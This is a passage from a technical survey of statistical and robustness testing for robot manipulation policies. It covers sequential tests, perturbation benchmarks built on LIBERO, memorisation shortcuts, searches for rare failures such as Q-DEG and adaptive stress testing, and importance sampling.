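STEP saves the most rollouts when the two policies' success rates are far apart. Snyder and colleagues compared two versions of a towel-folding policy, one of which had trained for longer. The two versions succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 rollouts each. STEP would have stopped after 19 rollouts per policy. If the maximum had been 500 rollouts per policy instead of 50, it would have stopped after 23, so a tester loses little by setting a high maximum. On three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 rollouts per policy, 32% and 29% fewer than two older sequential methods.

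### What graded scores save

With a binary success label, a robot that drops the last apple slice and one that never moves both count as failures. Testers can instead give each rollout a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the task's steps the robot completed. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential testing to such scores with a method called N-SCORE.

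N-SCORE keeps a running total of evidence, *X*, which starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, it multiplies *X* by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's score, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets using earlier rounds only. The test stops and declares the new policy better when *X* reaches 20. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.8 against 0.4 every time, *X* grows by 20% per round and passes 20 after 17 rounds.

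The threshold of 20 comes from a result about betting. Someone who starts with £1 and plays a game that is fair or worse has at most a 1-in-20 chance of reaching £20, however long they play. If the new policy is no better than the old one, *X* behaves like that person's money, so the false-positive rate is at most 5% no matter how often the tester checks the results.

This 5% is the chance of declaring a winner when the new policy is no better. *Beyond Binary Success* words its theorem as if it were the chance that a declared winner is no better, which is a different quantity that the proof doesn't bound. If one new policy in ten is a real improvement and the test has 80% power, about 36% of declared winners would be no better.

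Snyder and colleagues applied the methods to existing results from ten tasks, five simulated and five on real robots. The totals below include the rollouts of both policies.

| | Fixed number of rollouts | STEP (success or failure) | N-SCORE (graded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Graded scores reduced the number of rollouts by 53% in simulation and 24% on real robots compared with STEP. Most of the saving seems to come from the scores rather than from N-SCORE, because an older method for graded scores needed 604 rollouts in simulation and 260 on the real robots.

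A graded test shows which policy gets further through the task on average, and that may not be the policy that finishes more often. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a third pancake policy that picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 of its rollouts but completed the task in only 4, or about one in six. Its graded score would be fairly high, which is useful to a researcher looking for the weak step, but someone who needs finished pancakes would care more about the low completion rate. Testers can also get more information from each rollout by comparing how quickly policies succeed, or by combining real rollouts with simulated ones to narrow the interval.

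### The Toyota protocol

The real-robot results in the table come from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), one of the most careful comparisons so far. A team at the Toyota Research Institute trained large behavior models, which are policies trained on many tasks at once, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team then fine-tuned them on single tasks to test whether they did better than policies trained on one task from scratch.

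Each real task had 50 initial conditions, and every policy attempted each of them once. The team grouped the rollouts into bundles, each containing one rollout of every policy from the same initial condition. The order within a bundle was random, so that gradual changes in lighting or wear on the robot would affect all policies about equally. The operator didn't know which policy was in control. To reset the scene, the operator moved the objects until the live camera image matched a picture of the desired scene laid over it.

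The operator also filled in a form of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Clear questions matter because observers can disagree about what they saw. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes how three of its authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one called it a success. The Toyota team had other people re-grade about 27% of its nearly 2,700 real rollouts, and they disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases.

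Comparing three policies takes three pairwise tests, each of which could produce a false positive. The team therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons, so each pair had to pass at about 1.7%. It did not correct across the 16 simulated tasks. If all the policies were equally good, up to 0.8 tasks on average would still show a difference, so a surprising result on a single task deserves some suspicion.

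Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned models succeeded more often than the single-task policies, but 50 rollouts per policy were often too few to establish a difference on individual tasks. On the five long real-world tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple, success rates differed significantly in only two, and the share of completed steps in four. A sample of this size gives 80% power only for gaps in success rate of about 27 points or more, such as 50% against 77%.

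The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. The absolute rates are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the policies would be at an ordinary job.

### When rollouts are not independent

All these calculations assume that rollouts are independent draws from the conditions of interest. Rollouts that share an initial state, an object or an afternoon tend to succeed or fail together, and each one then adds less information. If rollouts come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same group, then *n* rollouts are worth

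n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0, they keep their full value. If ρ is 1, every group succeeds or fails as a whole, and only the number of groups counts.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies, running each policy five times from each of five initial states. The first policy succeeded in 72% of its 25 rollouts and the second in 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the states and mostly failed from a fourth. For the first policy, the correlation between rollouts from the same state, ρ, is between about 0.57 and 0.75, so its 25 rollouts provide only as much evidence about shirts in new positions as six to eight independent rollouts would.

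The correlation was lower in Cowling's repeated placements (ρ ≈ 0.09), where outcomes changed between passes almost as often as chance would predict.

Reusing initial states helps when comparing two policies, provided both get the same ones. If one shirt-folding policy had started mostly from the easy states and the other from the hard ones, the first would have looked far better even if the two were equally good. But the result may not carry over to other states. The towel-folding comparison used five initial states, ten times each, so its evidence is strong for those five and weaker for a towel that starts somewhere else.

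Reusing objects across rollouts has the same effect. The Toyota team tested policies on unfamiliar objects, using at least five new versions of each important object. If a task has five new mugs, each used in ten rollouts, and ρ is 0.3, the 50 rollouts provide about as much evidence about new mugs in general as 14 independent rollouts would.

A whole test session can also be a group. After their laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran the first shirt-folding policy from four of the same initial states. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from those states before the change, but it failed all 8 afterwards. If the true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 0.02%. An interval calculated from the earlier session would not have accounted for such a drop, because all of that session's rollouts took place before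 the reorganisation.

The trials also share the same trained network. Training involves chance, so the same method and data can produce a better or worse network. The Toyota team notes that its intervals describe individual networks and exclude this variation. To show that one training method is better than another, researchers would have to train several networks with each method and test them all.

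A tester with 50 rollouts who wants the most precise success rate should use 50 different initial states, but measuring consistency requires repeated runs from the same state. Running each of 25 states twice allows both measurements, and even with ρ at 0.6, the 50 rollouts would estimate the success rate about as precisely as 31 independent ones.

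## Testing under changed cameras, lighting, objects and instructions

Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policy was tested by accident when their laboratory was reorganised. In a perturbation benchmark, researchers make such changes on purpose and measure how much each one lowers the policy's success rate.

### How to build a perturbation benchmark

A tester starts with a task the policy can already do, because the success rate of a policy that always fails can't fall any further. The tester then changes one factor, such as the camera position, and keeps the goal and pass criterion the same. The changed task must still be possible. If a bowl is moved beyond the arm's reach, every policy will fail, however robust it is.

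Each changed rollout should start from the same scene as an unchanged one. The tester then calculates the share of nominal success that remains:

R = success rate under the change / nominal success rate.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this ratio relative robustness and reports it next to both success rates. The ratio can mislead on its own. A policy that drops from 20% to 18% keeps 90% of its success and one that drops from 95% to 76% keeps only 80%, but most people would still choose the second. Nominal success can mislead too. Two of the tested policies, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, both succeeded in 95.0% of nominal rollouts, but in only 57.4% and 49.7% of perturbed ones, respectively.

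### How a policy can score highly on LIBERO by memorising

Many perturbation benchmarks for VLAs are modified versions of LIBERO, which was released in 2023 to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. Each of its 40 tasks comes with 50 starting states. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that a test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as the matching training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, usually by too little for a person to notice. LIBERO places objects within regions 2 to 5 cm wide, according to Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*. A policy may therefore score highly by recognising the scene, moving to a remembered place and closing the gripper, without locating the object.

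*MINERVA* (2026) shows that a small policy can score highly without being able to read instructions. Its network has about half a million weights and receives the task number instead. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, re-ran it on all 2,000 starting states and measured 93.9% success. π0.5, which has more than 7,000 times as many weights, reached 96.2% in the same test.

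A policy could score 96% on LIBERO through memorisation or by finding each object by sight, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish the two. Scores this high also leave little room for improvement. Retraining *MINERVA*'s network with a different random seed shifts its score by about a point either way, so a one-point lead over another policy is weak evidence that it is better.

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited LIBERO and four other simulated benchmarks for four faults: tasks a policy can solve by a shortcut, differences too small to be statistically significant, gradual overfitting to the test, and scores that depend on where the training data came from. LIBERO had more than one of these faults. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 had fewer, although researchers cite them far less often as evidence of progress.

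### The first results: LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

In October 2025, two groups published harder versions of LIBERO. Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the instruction and the surroundings. They kept each change small enough that the task stayed possible. Some of their instruction changes also give the robot a new goal, so these changes test new tasks and are not perturbations in the sense used here.

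Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, all of which had scored above 90% on the original tasks. When the researchers moved the objects, success rates fell to almost zero, except in the Goal suite, where π0.5 scored 38% and the other two scored zero. When they moved an object further in steps, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 units of distance in the simulator, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. The arm typically went to where the object had been during training. In one case, they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the gripper still closed on the empty spot.

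*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests ten policies, several of them variants of OpenVLA, under changes to seven factors. The last column below averages the drops it reports.

| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average drop over ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | |
| Outside camera's position and angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 points |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 points |
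| Image noise and blur | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 points |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 points |

Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, but the camera change seems larger than that, since the camera could move to twice its original distance. The ranking of the factors also depends on how much the tester changes each one, and there is no common unit for comparing a moved camera with a reworded sentence.

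A camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot when the outside camera was moved or blacked out. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8% of rollouts when the outside camera moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. They almost always failed when both cameras were blacked out. The wrist camera probably also explains why changed lighting did these policies little harm, because its close-range view stays fairly stable.

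π0 scored 70.4% under changed layouts here but close to zero with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO. Part of the difference comes from what "layout" includes. Fei and colleagues combined two changes, extra objects on the table and a moved target, and extra objects cost π0 little. Moving the target cost a lot more, as it did in LIBERO-PRO.

Fei and colleagues used these experiments to build a benchmark of 10,030 tasks across five difficulty levels. The best policy in their first comparison, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6%.

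### Where the scores stand in 2026

Policies have improved a lot on LIBERO-Plus within a year. Higham and colleagues cite published scores of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% for a new policy. That policy scored 98.2% on the original tasks, so it kept about 89% of its nominal success. It succeeded in 96.2% of rollouts with changed starting poses, where no policy in the first comparison had passed 50%. It is still weak when the camera moves far or objects are rearranged.

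A lead of two points is hard to interpret because teams run the benchmark differently. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a 15% sample (1,506 tasks) with one rollout per task. For two policies that each succeed about 87% of the time, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 2.4 points in that sample, so it could easily hide a real lead of 2.1 points. Rollout counts also differ on LIBERO-PRO, where Zhou and colleagues ran 50 per task and *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) ran 20.

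### Does the policy follow the instruction or the layout?

Reworded instructions may cause only small losses because the model largely ignores instructions. Fei and colleagues suspected this and gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate in the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the arm tended to fetch the soup anyway. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result with a string of random letters, after which the robot picked up the usual bottle and put it in the basket.

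If each training scene has only one task, a policy can infer the task from the image and succeed in training without using the instruction. Rewording the instruction then doesn't reduce performance, because the policy wasn't using the original wording.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) made this easier to detect by testing four kinds of instruction: a paraphrase, an empty instruction, one from another task, and random English words. A version of ACT that received instructions lost almost none of its nominal success under any of them, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that it does not use its instructions. On two-armed tasks, π0.5 lost 64% of its nominal success with a paraphrase, 72% with no instruction, 88% with another task's instruction and 91% with random words.

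A robot that receives another task's instruction should stop doing the original task, so the 88% loss is partly a sign that π0.5 responds to its instructions. The loss under the paraphrased instruction is the real failure, because the task was unchanged and performance still fell nearly as much as with no instruction. These percentages are rough because π0.5 succeeded in only 12.6% of nominal rollouts on the two-armed tasks.

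Emukpere and colleagues designed an experiment to separate grasping from choosing the right object. Five objects lay on a simulated table, and the instruction named the one to grasp. They trained and tested SmolVLA with the objects in small regions, then in larger ones, and finally anywhere on the table. In a separate test, each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two only at test time. They ran 100 rollouts for each row of the results table.

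| Object placement | Grasped the right object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Object in a familiar region | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Object in a new region | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the policy relied on remembered places. SmolVLA had seen every object and every region, but not in those combinations. A policy that chose one of the five objects at random would have ended near the right one about 20% of the time. SmolVLA did so 2% of the time, which suggests that it went to regions where the named object had been during training.

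With objects anywhere on the table, SmolVLA did no better when trained on 100,000 demonstrations than on 10,000, and π0.5 improved only slightly. The task was possible, because the programs that recorded the demonstrations, which had access to each object's exact position, succeeded 85% to 98% of the time.

The results give less support for the "robust skills" in the paper's title. SmolVLA grasped something in 98% of rollouts with the smallest regions but in only 12% when objects could be anywhere, so grasping also depended on familiar positions. In the middle rows, the arm nearly always came within 5 cm of the right object but then missed it more than half the time. That looks more like poor aim within a remembered region than a misunderstood instruction.

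### Noisy joints, late commands and obstacles

LIBERO-Plus mostly changes what the camera sees. Chen and colleagues also disturbed the robot's readings of its own position and the commands sent to its motors. They tested seven policies under 22 perturbations at three strengths, with 13,200 perturbed rollouts per policy. π0.5 did best, but its success rate fell from 97.0% to 62.7%, well below its published 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus. How robust π0.5 appears therefore depends a good deal on which changes are tested.

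Covering part of the image reduced the policies' success the most, to 33% of its nominal level on average. Errors in the reported gripper position reduced it to 39%, although the images and instructions were unchanged. Delayed commands reduced it to 48%, and all seven policies got worse as the delay grew from one step to five. On real robots, networks and motors always add some delay.

Other averages hide large differences between policies. When irrelevant clauses were added to the instruction, five policies kept 60% or more of their success at the mildest strength, but OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA kept less than 2%. An engineer choosing a policy would learn more from these separate results than from the overall score, which covers 22 perturbations, ten of them visual and only three affecting the motors.

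Chen and colleagues stopped every rollout after 220 steps, whereas Sawada and Kasahara allowed 520 for the longest tasks. Some policies slow down under perturbation, and these could run out of steps and count as failures even if they would have finished the task with more time.

In most of these suites, extra objects are a visual distraction and don't block the arm. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) placed 6 to 15 obstacles in the space a two-armed robot had to move through, in simulated kitchens, an office and a study. They counted a collision only if the robot shifted another object by more than 1 cm, tilted it noticeably, or pressed on the furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons.

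Obstacles lowered π0.5's success rate from 70% to 61%. If successes with a collision count as failures, the rate fell from 66% to 48%, so about a fifth of its successes among obstacles involved a collision. Six obstacles caused most of the drop, and adding more made little further difference.

Li and colleagues also applied 13 perturbations to the images, objects and instructions, which lowered success by only two points on average. Visual changes raised it slightly, while reworded instructions lowered it by six to eight points. They conclude that current policies are more sensitive to the wording of an instruction than to visual changes, nearly the opposite of what Fei and colleagues found.

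The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues used much milder visual changes. They blurred images with a filter half a pixel wide, shifted them by at most five pixels, and never moved the camera to a new viewpoint. In LIBERO-MOR, out-of-focus blur ranges from half a pixel to four pixels, and π0.5 kept only 34% of its success on average across the three blur strengths. The policies in RoboPRO had also trained on more varied scenes. RoboPRO's results show that mild visual noise is no longer a serious problem for these policies, but they don't show how the policies would perform if the camera were knocked out of position.

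Colosseum V2 adds variety in the tasks, with 28 for one or two arms, and has 19 perturbations, including changes in object size. Some perturbations made a task easier. For example, the robot scooped up a larger banana more often than the original one. A weakness of the benchmark is that nominal success rates are low, which leaves little room for performance to drop. ACT averaged 29.2% on the one-armed tasks and π0.5 averaged 21.2%. Morgan and colleagues therefore excluded tasks with less than 10% nominal success when they averaged the effects of perturbations.

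### Several changes at once

A robot in a new building may face a moved camera, dimmer light and an unfamiliar way of giving instructions on the same day. *BridgeVLA* (2025) describes a test in the first Colosseum benchmark that combined all 12 of the benchmark's perturbations. Such a test gives a combined success rate, but it doesn't show whether an engineer could have predicted that rate from the results for each change alone.

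Before running any policy, Sawada and Kasahara fixed 400 configurations, ten for each LIBERO task. A configuration is a starting scene with a preset value for each of six factors: the camera, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, the wording of the instruction, and the errors and delays between a command and the resulting movement. They ran each configuration with each factor changed alone, then with all six changed together, using the same values. They repeated this at three severities. At the highest, the camera swung up to 28° sideways and commands lagged by up to 130 milliseconds.

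Adding 2,000 nominal rollouts brought the total to 10,400 per policy, or 62,400 across the six policies: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, SmolVLA, VLA-JEPA and PredVLA.

The simplest way to predict how many configurations will pass all six single-factor tests is to multiply the six success rates, which assumes that the factors cause failures independently. For five of the six policies, more configurations passed than this predicted at every severity, because the same difficult scenes tended to fail under several changes. Part of the gap arises because the product counts failures under nominal conditions once for each factor. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 96.7% of nominal rollouts, so its product would be 0.967⁶, or about 82%, even if no perturbation had any effect.

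A better prediction of the combined success rate is the share of configurations that passed all six single tests. It can be wrong in two ways. In an emergent failure, a configuration passes all six single tests but fails the combined one. In a compensated success, it fails at least one single test but passes the combined one. The table shows four of the 18 combinations of policy and severity, as percentages of the 400 configurations. The net difference is the combined success rate minus the share that passed all six single tests.

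| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Net difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | +0.25 points (−6.0 to +6.5) |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | −4.0 points (−10.0 to +2.25) |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | −7.0 points (−13.5 to −0.5) |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | −11.0 points (−19.5 to −2.75) |

OpenVLA-OFT's combined success rate was almost exactly as predicted, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The prediction was wrong for 27% of the individual configurations. The net difference was statistically significant in ten of the 18 combinations. The intervals for the other eight are wide, so a moderate difference could still exist in those.

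Sawada and Kasahara interpret the changed outcomes as effects of combining perturbations, but some could be due to chance. π0.5, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA are among the policies that choose their actions partly at random. At the mild severity, 88% of VLA-JEPA's configurations passed all six single tests and 87% passed the combined one. If the two results were independent, 11.4% of configurations (0.88 × 0.13) would be emergent failures, compared with the 9.75% measured.

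Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for these three policies with new random seeds and found similar rates of both kinds of error, but luck would also produce similar rates each time. A better check would be whether the same configurations changed outcome in both experiments. The 27% and 29% for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are more convincing evidence, because those policies don't choose their actions at random and so sampling can't explain their results.

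Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair, to see whether two changes together reduce success more than their separate effects imply. For example, if a moved camera reduces success to 60% of its nominal rate and noise reduces it to 80%, multiplying the two predicts 48% for both together. Success under paired changes was consistently lower than the product of the separate effects.

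Single-factor results therefore predict the average combined success rate roughly, and predict poorly which scenes will fail. They are most useful for ruling policies out. For example, PredVLA nearly always failed when only the instructions were paraphrased, and its combined success rate never rose above 1.2%. A policy that passes every single-factor test still needs the combined test, which adds only one rollout per configuration.

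### Does training on the perturbations spoil the test?

If a policy was trained with moved cameras, they are nominal conditions for it, and its score with them is a nominal success rate. LIBERO-Plus would then be a larger version of LIBERO.

Fei and colleagues provide the best evidence on this objection. They used their perturbation software to generate more than 20,000 successful demonstrations, trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them and tested it again. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so the objection is largely right about camera changes.

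It is less convincing for the robot's starting pose, where success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. A policy may not learn to handle every perturbation it is trained on, and a benchmark can still reveal which ones it hasn't learned to handle.

The 92.8% is also useful to an engineer whose camera will stay within the range covered in training. Training on the conditions a robot will meet is good practice, and RoboPRO shows how much it can help. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on 8,000 demonstrations without obstacles, and it succeeded in 71.2% of clear scenes and 23.8% of cluttered ones. When they trained it on 8,000 demonstrations with obstacles instead, it succeeded in 66.7% of clear scenes and 55.4% of cluttered ones. Its success rate in clear scenes was less than five points lower, even though none of these demonstrations showed a clear scene.

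The benefit is smaller for new kinds of change. Li and colleagues trained their policies on 20 simple rewordings of each instruction and tested them on five harder kinds of rewording, such as calling bread "the baked item". Success still fell by six to eight points.

A policy can also fit the benchmark without training on any perturbed images. Higham and colleagues note that VLANeXt's designers tried many combinations of components and kept the one with the highest LIBERO-Plus score. Its score of 83.9% is therefore probably somewhat higher than it would be on new changes of the same kind.

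To test whether a policy copes with changes it hasn't trained on, a tester has to keep at least one whole factor out of both the training data and the design decisions. Teams should state which factors they trained on, since a 90% success rate with moved cameras means something different for a policy trained on thousands of camera positions. Publishing the results reveals the held-out factor, which is one reason to search for new failures automatically instead of relying on a fixed list.

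## Searching for rare failures

A fixed list of perturbations covers only the conditions its designers thought of, and few of their combinations. If a scene has 25 adjustable features, such as the position of each object and lamp, testing every combination of three values per feature takes 3²⁵ rollouts, or about 850 billion.

Random sampling can produce any combination, but most of its rollouts are of scenes the policy can already handle. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot, Go2, that failed on uneven ground in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts.

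### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

An engineer improving a policy needs to find failures. Even a single failure is useful if it recurs when the scene is repeated, however rare the scene. Someone deciding whether to deploy the robot needs an estimate of how often it will fail, which depends on how common each scene is.

A search for failures can't provide an estimate of how often a robot fails in ordinary use, because it targets hard scenes. If a search finds 200 scenes in which a robot drops a glass, the robot might drop one glass a day in ordinary use or one in ten years.

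### One search loop, step by step

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, built a search loop called Q-DEG and ran it on LIBERO's Spatial suite. The instruction stays fixed. The scene is a list of 25 numbers that give the positions of the objects and the lamp, the camera's position and angle, and the colours of the background and reflections. Starting from a task's default scene, the loop repeats five steps:

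1. An optimiser draws eight new scenes from a bell-shaped distribution over the 25 numbers.
2. A second program repairs scenes that no longer fit the instruction. If the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the two are now far apart, the program moves them together, changing the scene as little as possible.
3. The policy attempts each scene four times, and the share of failures is the scene's score. A scene with four failures scores zero, because the policy has no success there to learn from.
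4. The program files each scene in a grid of 100 × 100 cells, using the activations inside the policy's network at the start of the rollout. Scenes that produce similar activations go into the same cell.
5. The optimiser receives each scene's score minus a threshold for its cell, and shifts its distribution towards the scenes with the best results.

The threshold keeps the search from returning to the same weakness. Each cell's threshold starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each higher score, and the reward for a scene is its score minus the threshold. If every scene in a cell scores 0.75, the reward is 0.75 for the first and 0.675 for the second. After ten scenes the threshold is about 0.49, so the next reward is only 0.26. A new kind of scene can then bring a higher reward even if its failure rate is lower. If no new scene beats its threshold, the search restarts from the worst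 scene in one of the filled cells.

Zhao and colleagues compared this loop with simpler methods, giving each one 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes. They counted the scenes in which the policy failed at least once but not every time. Drawing all 25 numbers uniformly from their full ranges produced 179 such scenes for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. In most of the other scenes, the policies failed every time. When scenes were drawn close to the default instead, the two stronger policies rarely failed. An optimiser that searched for failures without the grid found many, but they clustered around a few configurations.

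Some of the failures found are probably due to chance. Even with its nominal success rate of 98.4% in every scene, π0.5 would have failed at least once in about 50 of 800 scenes.

Zhao and colleagues then trained π0.5 further on its own successful rollouts from the scenes Q-DEG had found. They tested it on scenes they had kept out of the training:

| Test scenes | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|
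| Default tasks | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| Found by sampling near the default | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| Found by the optimiser without the grid | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| Found by Q-DEG | 38.0% | 81.8% |

The extra training fixed most failures of the kind Q-DEG had found, but it barely helped with the scenes from the other optimiser. Fixing every failure from one search therefore doesn't mean that few are left. Running the search again on the repaired policy would be a better check.

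The 38.0% is also a poor way to compare policies, because each policy faced scenes chosen to defeat it in particular. π0-FAST succeeded in 54.8% of the scenes that Q-DEG found for it, a higher rate than π0.5's, but only 29.2% of the time in the scenes found near the default.

Scoring scenes with four failures as zero makes sense for collecting training data, but it is a drawback in a test. A scene in which the robot always fails may be impossible, or it may expose the robot's most serious weakness. A tester could find out which by having a person steer the robot through the scene. The tester should also recreate the important failures on a real robot, in case the simulator caused them.

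### Adaptive stress testing

Q-DEG doesn't account for how likely a scene is. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The method treats the system as a black box. At each time step, a reinforcement-learning program called the solver chooses a disturbance, and the simulator returns the disturbance's probability and whether a failure has occurred.

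The solver's reward adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, so a more likely sequence of disturbances gets a higher reward. Suppose one robot failure requires a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another requires three independent disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The three together have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the solver gets a higher reward for finding the second failure.

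*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a penalty for runs that end without a failure. The solver also loses points in these runs according to how far the system was from failing. It loses fewer points when two aircraft pass 200 metres apart than when they pass 2,000 metres apart, so it can improve before it has caused any collision. For a robot arm, a tester could use the clearance between the gripper and an obstacle, or how close a grasp came to slipping.

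*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and found that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than an older tree-search method, with less computation. Lee also describes a variant that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. This would suit robot policies, because a newly trained policy can lose abilities that the old one had.

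The failure rate includes every way a robot can fail, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. For example, a thousand other failures, each a hundredth as likely as that one, would together be ten times as common.

### Searching instructions, shapes and predicted failures

The same approach works for other parts of a task. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) searches for instructions that a robot should be able to follow but doesn't. For example, a robot trained on "Turn off the light" should also obey "Shut off the LED light". The instructions have to be feasible in the current scene and within what the robot was trained to do. They also have to be varied, because many versions of one awkward phrase reveal only one weakness. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) changes the shapes of objects instead, and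 finds small deformations that make policies fail at grasping, inserting parts and opening drawers.

All these searches need many rollouts, which are slow and sometimes dangerous on a real arm. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, tried to avoid most of them. They recorded a limited set of rollouts under varied colours, objects and lighting, and trained a network to turn each image and its description into 512 numbers, so that rollouts with the same outcome lay close together. A reinforcement-learning program then searched this space for failures. At each step it looked up the outcome of the nearest recorded rollout instead of running the robot.

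The program ranked a failed rollout as riskier than a successful one in 80.7% of pairs, averaged over three simulated tasks. The language model GPT-4o did so in 54.3% of pairs after seeing five examples, and guessing would give 50%. On 21 variations absent from its training, the program's accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four combinations of task and policy.

The method in *RoboMD* predicts failures, so a tester still has to run the highest-ranked scenes. It is also likely to miss failures that look unlike anything in the recorded rollouts. But it can save effort. Training a cube-lifting policy on 1.3 GB of data from the failures the method ranked highest raised the policy's accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, while training on a 9.0 GB set of failures raised it only to 85.5%. *RoboMD* describes the larger set in one place as all the known failures and in another as a random selection.

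### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate from deliberately hard scenes, a tester has to correct for having chosen them. Importance sampling does this with weights. Let *p(x)* be the probability of scene *x* in real use, and *q(x)* its probability in the test. Each failure counts as

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

and the estimated failure rate over *n* rollouts is the sum of the failures' weights divided by *n*. A scene that appears 100 times as often in the test as in real use gets a weight of 1/100, so on average the two effects cancel.

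Suppose a robot loads a dishwasher. One task in 1,000 involves a clear glass in direct sunlight. The robot drops the glass in 20% of those tasks and never fails otherwise, so its true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.02%. A test of 1,000 random rollouts has an 82% chance of showing no failures.

Now suppose the tester gives each rollout a 50% chance of being a sunlit glass. Each sunlit failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. About 100 of the 1,000 rollouts will fail, and the estimate is

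100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

The 95% interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.024%. Random sampling would need roughly 555,000 rollouts to be as precise.

The estimate is only as accurate as *p(x)*, the tester's model of how common each scene is. If sunlit glasses make up one task in 100, the true failure rate is 0.2%, but the test will still give 0.02% with the same narrow interval. Extra rollouts will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Leaving a scene out of the model altogether is worse. If one task in 200 involves a wet glass, which the robot drops half the time, wet glasses add 0.25 percentage points to the failure rate, more than twelve times the test's estimate of the total.

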